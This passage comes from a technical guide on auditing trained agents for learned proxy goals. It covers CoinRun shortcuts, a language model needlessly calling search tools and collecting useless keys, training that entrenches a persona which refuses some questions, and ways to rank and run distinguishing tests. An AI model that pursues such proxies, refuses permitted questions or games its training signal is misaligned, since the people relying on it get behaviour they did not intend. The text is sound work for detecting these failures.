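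Yang and colleagues also varied how often one cue, the instruction about answer tags, came with a factual question. When 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, it still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70% the increase was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 2 points or less. The drop between 80% and 70% comes from one cue with a single training run at each level, which is too little evidence for an auditor to treat 80% as a safe limit.

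At 80%, one in five questions with the cue was an exception, but the agent still learned the shortcut. In CoinRun, by contrast, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels changed what most agents learned. One likely reason for the difference is that a needless search reduces the agent's reward very little. On GSM8K, the agent searched far more often when questions had the web-index label, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. When the researchers added a penalty for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, the needless searches almost disappeared.

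### Preferences from before the current training

An agent may also prefer a feature that has never earned reward in the environment under audit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square. They didn't train it on the task. In some mazes the model needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key and reached the goal. Other mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless.

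The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It rarely made a wrong move, but 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key, though some would have done so by chance. In another set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without the key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

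Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, but they didn't examine that data. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have drawn attention to the key. In either case, an auditor who studied only the maze and its goal would have no reason to expect the preference for keys. The agents in Keys and Chests also collected keys they couldn't use, but the ratio of keys to chests in training explained that behavior.

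Further training can strengthen a preference that a model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a model that chooses between several fixed policies, using policy i with probability w_i. Reinforcement learning adjusts a score η_i for each policy, and a higher score means a higher probability. If r_i is the policy's average reward and R̄ is the average over all the policies, the score changes at the rate

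dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄).

Suppose two policies earn the same high reward, but the model starts out using one 60% of the time and the other 30%. A third policy, which it uses 10% of the time, earns less. Training raises the scores of both high-reward policies, but the first policy's score rises twice as fast at the start because the model uses it twice as often. The ratio between their probabilities therefore grows, even though they earn the same reward. If one policy pursues the intended goal and the other pursues a proxy, training can increase the lead of whichever one the model used more at the start.

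Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that earlier training can determine what later training produces. They first taught a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the underlying questions were the same. The reward had favored imitating Alice, which included refusing B questions.

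This case is artificial, because the researchers built the two characters into the model, but it shows that the same reward could have very different effects on a model with a different history. An audit should therefore include a record of the agent's earlier training, with the goals and data of each stage. If that record isn't available, the auditor can test the model in distinguishing situations before and after the new training.

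## Choosing which candidate features to test

An audit can easily list more candidate features than anyone can afford to test. In small mazes, exhaustive testing is possible: Brown and Young's tests of their 298 agents came to about 8.2 million episodes. If an agent works for an hour on each task, even a few hundred episodes may cost too much. The auditor then needs *triage*, a procedure for turning a long list of candidates into a few test runs:

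1. Merge candidates that no available test can separate, and record each merged group as unresolved.
2. Estimate how likely the agent is to have learned each remaining candidate, how much harm that would do, and what a test would cost.
3. Revise these estimates with cheap screens.
4. Write down what each candidate predicts under each possible shift, and choose the shift that tells the most for its cost.
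5. Run it, update the estimates and choose again.
6. Spend part of the budget on low-ranked candidates drawn at random, and stop by a rule set in advance.

### Merging candidates that no test can separate

An auditor should group two candidates together if they predict the same behavior in every situation the auditor can create. The earlier list for CoinRun included ending the episode early without dying. Adding a harmless exit to the level would distinguish this goal from reaching the coin only if the agent recognized the exit, and it never encountered one in training. Teaching it about exits might change its goal. The auditor should therefore record "coin or early ending, unresolved", along with the test that would distinguish the two if it became possible.

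Coinciding in the training data is not enough reason to merge candidates. Merging works for reworded text patterns, like those Ravuru and Srivastava merged, but the purpose of a CoinRun test is to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

Tests can also be duplicates. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studies how to identify one hypothesis among many by asking yes-or-no questions. He groups questions if each hypothesis implies the same answer to all of them, since any question in the group is then as informative as another. An auditor likewise needs only the shift that is easiest to test from each group.

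Some differences between candidates don't affect any decision. If the designers would retrain the agent whichever proxy it had learned, they only need to know whether it learned the intended goal. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) show in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that ignoring this can lead to many unnecessary tests. In their example there are n equally likely hypotheses and n tests, each of which detects exactly one hypothesis, and the only question is whether the last hypothesis is true. Running the last test is enough to find out. A rule that chooses tests only by how many hypotheses they are expected to eliminate scores all n tests equally, so it may need n/2 tests on average, or 25 if there are 50 candidates.

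### Scoring the rest

Five things bear on whether a candidate deserves a test:

- how little reward the proxy loses in training
- how easily this kind of agent learns the feature, for which the experiments on color, shape and earlier training give rough guidance
- signs that the trained agent relies on it, such as a group of failures or a bright area on a saliency map
- how much harm the agent would do by pursuing it
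- what the test would cost

Rating each of these from 0 to 10 and taking a weighted average can lead an auditor to test a harmless proxy first. Suppose a proxy gets 9 for losing no reward in training, 9 for ease of learning, 8 for signs of reliance, 9 for ease of testing and 0 for harm. With equal weights it averages 7, so it ranks above a proxy that gets 6 for everything, because its high rating for ease of testing offsets the 0 for harm. The average also counts some evidence several times, since the first three ratings all concern whether the agent learned the feature. Anyone who sets the weights is making judgments about these matters, but the final score doesn't show what they were.

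A ranking based on probabilities makes those judgments explicit but requires more from the auditor. The auditor has to assign each candidate a probability of being the learned goal and reserve some probability for goals that nobody has listed. They also have to estimate how likely each test result would be under each candidate, and put harm and cost in comparable units. Reward loss, ease of learning and signs of reliance then count as evidence that raises or lowers a candidate's probability.

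These probabilities will often be guesses, so an auditor should try several sets of them to see whether the ranking changes.

### Cheap screens

A screen is a quick check that raises or lowers the auditor's estimate that an agent relies on a feature, before a full test. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of agents that rely on the feature and in 20% of agents that don't. If the auditor initially put the probability of reliance at 20%, seeing the sign raises it to 50%. Not seeing the sign lowers it to about 6%, so the feature moves down the list of candidates but stays on it.

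#### Exceptions already in the logs

The screen that takes the least work is to search existing recordings, with no new runs, for episodes where the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior, and check what the agent did. Ravuru and Srivastava's quick test is a version of this for text that uses examples whose label contradicts the pattern.

This screen finds nothing if the confounding is complete. If there are only a few exceptions, an agent that follows the goal in all of them may still follow the proxy in others. For example, an agent that follows the proxy in 26% of exceptions has about a 5% chance of following the goal in ten out of ten. The recordings may also come from earlier in training, when the agent behaved differently, or show episodes that the agent has memorized.

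#### Edited observations

The auditor can also edit saved images, feed them to the policy and see whether the action probabilities change, without running the game. In CoinRun, the auditor could paint a coin just to the left of the agent, which should make a coin-seeking agent more likely to turn around. Painting a same-sized patch of background there instead shows how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

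Erasing or blurring only one object can miss a confounded feature, so the auditor should erase the coin and the wall together as well as separately. The auditor should measure the policy's output rather than the value estimate, which can depend on a different feature. The edited images may look unlike anything from training, and a change in one action doesn't show where the agent would end up.

#### A handful of episodes

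The most demanding screen is a short run in an altered environment. A few episodes are enough when two candidates would lead to sharply different behavior. Suppose an agent would run past a moved coin 95% of the time if it were pursuing the end of the level, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it were pursuing the coin. Running past the coin three times in a row is then about 860 times as likely if the agent is pursuing the end of the level. In imitation learning, de Haan and colleagues needed only tens of episodes to choose among policies that used different inputs.

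If the predicted rates are 60% and 40%, ten episodes that split six to four favor one goal over the other by a factor of only 2.25. Short runs also miss behavior that appears only in unusual levels or late in long episodes. In their study of altered Atari games, Blüml and colleagues ran 30 episodes for each agent and game. They considered this enough to establish that scores had fallen consistently, which takes less evidence than finding out why they fell.

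### A table of candidates and shifts

To plan the full tests, the auditor writes down what each candidate predicts under each shift. Take six candidates for CoinRun: the coin, the right-hand end (the farthest point to the right that the agent can reach), the end wall, rightward motion, anything with the coin's color, and anything with the coin's shape. Three possible shifts are:

- *Side ledge.* The coin stands on a ledge partway along the level, off the direct route.
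- *Halfway decoys.* The coin is in its usual place, but halfway along there is a copy of the end wall that the agent can walk through, with a worthless yellow square beside it.
- *Blocked start.* A solid copy of the end wall stands just to the right of the start, with a worthless red ball at its foot. The coin is in view to the left, where a path also leads up and over the wall to the rest of the level.

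| Candidate goal | Side ledge | Halfway decoys | Blocked start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Climbs to the ledge | Runs on | Goes left |
| Right-hand end | Runs past | Runs on | Goes left |
| End wall | Runs past | Stops halfway | Stays at the wall |
| Rightward motion | Runs past | Runs on | Stays at the wall |
| Coin's color | Climbs to the ledge | Stops halfway | Goes left |
| Coin's shape | Climbs to the ledge | Runs on | Stays by the ball |

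If each shift has two possible outcomes, k shifts have 2^k possible combinations of outcomes. Two candidates that share a combination remain confounded, so k shifts can separate at most 2^k candidates. Two shifts can separate at most four candidates, so six candidates need at least three shifts. Equivalently, Nowak states that identifying one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no questions, or about 2.6 for six hypotheses.

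These three shifts reach this limit because no two rows of the table are the same, though three shifts don't always do so. Dropping any one of them would make some candidates impossible to tell apart. For example, without the halfway decoys, the other two shifts couldn't separate the coin from its color, or the end wall from rightward motion.

Nowak's rule is to ask next the question that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly. The side ledge and the blocked start each divide the six candidates three and three. The halfway decoys divide them two and four, and sometimes an uneven split is the best available. The auditor can learn more from such a test by recording more than two outcomes. If the copied wall and the yellow square stood some distance apart, where the agent stopped would show which of them it was seeking.

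Two of the eight combinations match no candidate. In one of them, the agent runs past the ledge, stops halfway and goes left at the blocked start. If an auditor sees this repeatedly, the list of candidates is probably incomplete.

Langosco and colleagues' published tests with a moved coin and a permeable wall suggested that the agent's goal was to move right. But an agent trying to get as far right as possible would also have run past the coin and through the wall, so the tests are consistent with two rows of the table.

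The predictions are guesses about how a learned goal would carry over to the test. In training, touching the coin always ended the episode, so nobody knows whether an agent attracted to yellow would stay at a yellow square that doesn't disappear or touch it and move on. The auditor should write the predictions down before running the test, because afterward almost any behavior can be made to fit a favorite candidate.

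### Expected information gain

Counting candidates treats them all as equally likely. *Bayesian experimental design* uses probabilities instead. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the field, and *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces its use of information theory to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. The *expected information gain* of a test is the average amount by which its result will reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses:

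EIG = H(Y) − Σ_θ p(θ) H(Y | θ), where H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the result of the test, θ is a candidate and p(θ) is its current probability. H(Y) measures how uncertain the result is before the test, and the sum measures how uncertain it would be if the auditor knew the agent's goal. The gain is therefore the mutual information between the result and the candidate. A test is most useful when its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the auditor knew the goal.

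If there is no noise, the sum is zero and only the split matters. A test that divides the auditor's belief 50/50 gains 1 bit. One that divides it 95/5 gains

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits,

because the result will usually be the one the auditor expected.

#### A ranking by cost

Suppose an auditor assigns a probability of 35% to rightward motion, 25% to the right-hand end, 15% each to the end wall and the coin, 7% to the coin's color and 3% to its shape. These probabilities are invented, and so are the costs, which cover both building the levels and running the agent.

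| Shift | How it splits belief | Expected gain (bits) | Cost (hours) | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side ledge | 25/75 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Halfway decoys | 22/78 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Blocked start | 53/47 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.12 |

The blocked start would yield the most information, but the auditor tests the side ledge first because it takes so little time. If the agent runs past the ledge, three candidates remain: rightward motion at 47%, the right-hand end at 33% and the end wall at 20%. The halfway decoys would now yield 0.72 bits (0.18 per hour) and the blocked start 0.92 bits (0.11 per hour), so the auditor tests the decoys next. If the agent runs past those too, only the blocked start can separate the last two candidates.

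All three tests take 14 hours. In this order, the auditor can skip the blocked start if the agent stops at the decoys, which has a 22% probability, so the expected time is about 12 hours. Starting with equal probabilities for all six candidates gives the same ranking, so in this example the uncertain probabilities matter less than how long the tests take.

Choosing the best test at each step doesn't always give the best overall plan. For noiseless tests, Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of greedy rule requires at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the expected testing effort of the best plan, where p_min is the probability of the least likely candidate. If p_min is 3%, the bound is about 4.5 times, which is a weak guarantee. With only a few shifts, the auditor can instead calculate the expected effort for every order.

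Golovin and colleagues also show that greedy rules can fail badly when tests are useful only in combination. Controls are a common example. An auditor needs a run with an invisible coin to tell whether the agent's contacts with a visible coin were accidents. But a greedy rule would give that run a gain of zero, because its result alone provides no information about the agent's goal.

#### Noise and lost skills

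Suppose the agent does the opposite of what its goal predicts in 10% of episodes. Even an auditor who knew the goal would then have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result of an episode. This reduces the information gained from one episode from 1 bit to 0.53 bits with a 50/50 split, and from 0.29 to 0.12 bits with a 95/5 split.

Nowak's simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, the majority of three episodes is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9%. These figures assume independent errors. If the agent overlooks a particular ledge because of the background, it will do so every time, so the repeats should use different levels.

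An agent may also lack the skill that a shift requires. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent trained on them may be poor at finding a route that starts to the left. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent can't cope with the blocked start. If this failure were easy to recognize, the expected gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.5.

In this test, though, an agent that couldn't find its way left would stay at the wall, just like an agent attracted to the wall or to rightward motion. This possibility lowers the gain to 0.32 bits. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the agent would fail in the same way each time. The auditor could first check whether the agent ever turns left to get around an obstacle, or try the blocked start on an agent already known to seek coins. Choosing shifts that make the game no harder, as Blüml and colleagues did for Atari, is better still.

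#### Reward at stake

Information gain takes no account of harm. A test that separates two almost equivalent goals can gain as much information as one that separates a useful agent from a dangerous one. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this in a related problem, where a program watches an expert act and tries to infer the reward function that the expert is pursuing. Their method chooses the environment T that achieves

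max_T min_π E_R [ V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ].

R is a possible reward function, weighted by current belief. V*(R, T) is the best return any policy could get under R in environment T, and V^π(R, T) is the return policy π gets. The method therefore looks for the environment where the best compromise between the possible goals would lose the most return. The paper argues that resolving uncertainty about situations no good policy would reach is wasteful. An auditor can apply the same idea by favoring tests that separate candidates with very different consequences in deployment.

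### How much evidence there is for any of these rules

Nobody appears to have measured which rule for ordering tests finds a trained agent's learned goal soonest. Kleine Buening and colleagues come closest. In one of their experiments, an expert went to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava. A program tried to locate the goal squares from the expert's demonstrations, and could add obstacles to the maze. It located all three after three mazes chosen by their rule, with two demonstrations in each. It did not after three random mazes, or after watching the same maze three times. Some of the random mazes were impossible to solve and revealed nothing.

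The researchers also tested four tasks with continuous movement. They gave the program 50 demonstrations in total, either spread across a few environments chosen from 20 or all from one. They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and scored them in environments where the expert had given no demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random actions.

| Task | Environments chosen by the rule | Environments chosen at random | One fixed environment |
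|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The standard errors range from 2 to 13 points. Carefully chosen environments beat randomly chosen ones in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two, where the differences are within the margin of error. Randomly chosen environments did at least as well as a single environment in every task, and much better in two. This suggests that an auditor benefits more reliably from testing in several different situations than from choosing them carefully. The evidence is only indirect, because an expert stays competent in a new environment and a trained agent may not.

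Golovin and colleagues compared selection rules on a different kind of hypothesis. They used people's choices between gambles to work out which of several economic theories best described each person. Their own rule, which aims to separate groups of hypotheses, typically did better than information gain. There is no evidence on whether this would hold for agents.

### A wasted run and a missed proxy

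During triage, keeping a candidate that the agent doesn't use wastes a run, but the auditor knows in advance roughly what that run will require. Discarding a candidate that the agent does use can do much more damage, because the remaining tests were chosen to separate the other candidates and may never reveal the mistake.

Suppose the agent had learned to move right, but the auditor had removed rightward motion from the list of six candidates. The agent would run past both the ledge and the decoys. Of the five remaining candidates, only the right-hand end predicts both results. The auditor would stop after two tests, certain of the wrong answer, without running the blocked-start test that could have exposed the mistake. Wrongly keeping the coin's shape on the list would have added at most one unnecessary test.

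When a test costs much less than the damage it could prevent, a feature is worth testing even if the agent is unlikely to have learned it. Suppose a test costs $200 and an agent that learned the proxy would cause $50,000 of damage in deployment. The test is then worth running if the probability that the agent learned the proxy is above 200/50,000, or 0.4%. This assumes that the test would certainly reveal the proxy and that the designers could then fix the problem at little cost. If the test would reveal the proxy only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.8%.

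Quick screens can miss features the agent uses, which is a dangerous mistake, and the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of features used. If an agent uses five of the listed features and a screen has an independent 10% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 41%.

#### Keeping a random sample

To find out how often triage discards the wrong candidates, an auditor has to test some of the discarded ones. A few rules make this more useful:

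- Set aside a fixed share of the budget, perhaps 10% or 20%, before seeing any results.
- Draw the sample at random from everything ranked too low to test, including candidates that failed a screen.
- Give these candidates the full test, not another screen.
- If the agent turns out to use any of them, find out why they ranked so low, and go through the other discarded candidates again.

Testing a small sample of the discarded candidates is more useful for measuring how well the screening worked than for finding proxies. If an auditor tests 15 of 150 discarded candidates and the agent uses none of them, the agent could still be using up to about 25 of the 150, at 95% confidence.

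The auditor can cover more candidates by adding them to tests that will run anyway. If an agent reliably goes for the coin in a level where ten low-ranked proxies all lead elsewhere, that one test is evidence against all ten.

Some runs should also change things that no candidate mentions. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian design can fail badly when none of the listed hypotheses is true, because it may keep choosing similar tests. In their extreme example, a researcher assumes that a relationship is a straight line. The most informative measurements are then always at the two ends, so the researcher never sees that the line bends in the middle. Similarly, an auditor who chose every test from the CoinRun table would only move coins, walls and colored shapes. A batch of levels with many properties changed at random might produce behavior that no candidate predicts, provided the auditor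 first checks that the levels are solvable.

### When to stop

With noisy tests, an auditor can't wait for certainty. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that the probability of error stays above zero even after every available test. In the CoinRun example, the coin, its color and its shape start with a combined probability of 25%. If 10% of episodes give misleading results, one run past the ledge reduces this to 3.6%, and a second to 0.4%. The auditor has to decide beforehand what probability is low enough to stop testing.

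Testing can reasonably stop when any of these is true:

- One candidate, or one unresolved group, has passed a probability set in advance, such as 95%.
- All the candidates that remain likely would lead to the same decision, such as retraining with the coin in varied places.
- No remaining test is worth its cost, given the harm it could prevent.
- The budget has run out.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a result that supports a stricter version of the third condition. If their measure of loss falls to zero, the average of the remaining reward functions gives an optimal policy in every environment available for testing. Further tests in those environments could still reveal which reward function is right, but that wouldn't change the best policy there. The result doesn't extend to environments the auditor can't build.

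None of these conditions applies if the agent keeps doing something that no candidate predicts. The percentages only compare the listed candidates with each other, so a candidate can reach 95% because the others fit even worse. The auditor should add new candidates, give them some probability and start the selection again. If the budget has run out by then, the record should list every candidate the tests didn't rule out, every group they couldn't separate and every feature nobody tested.
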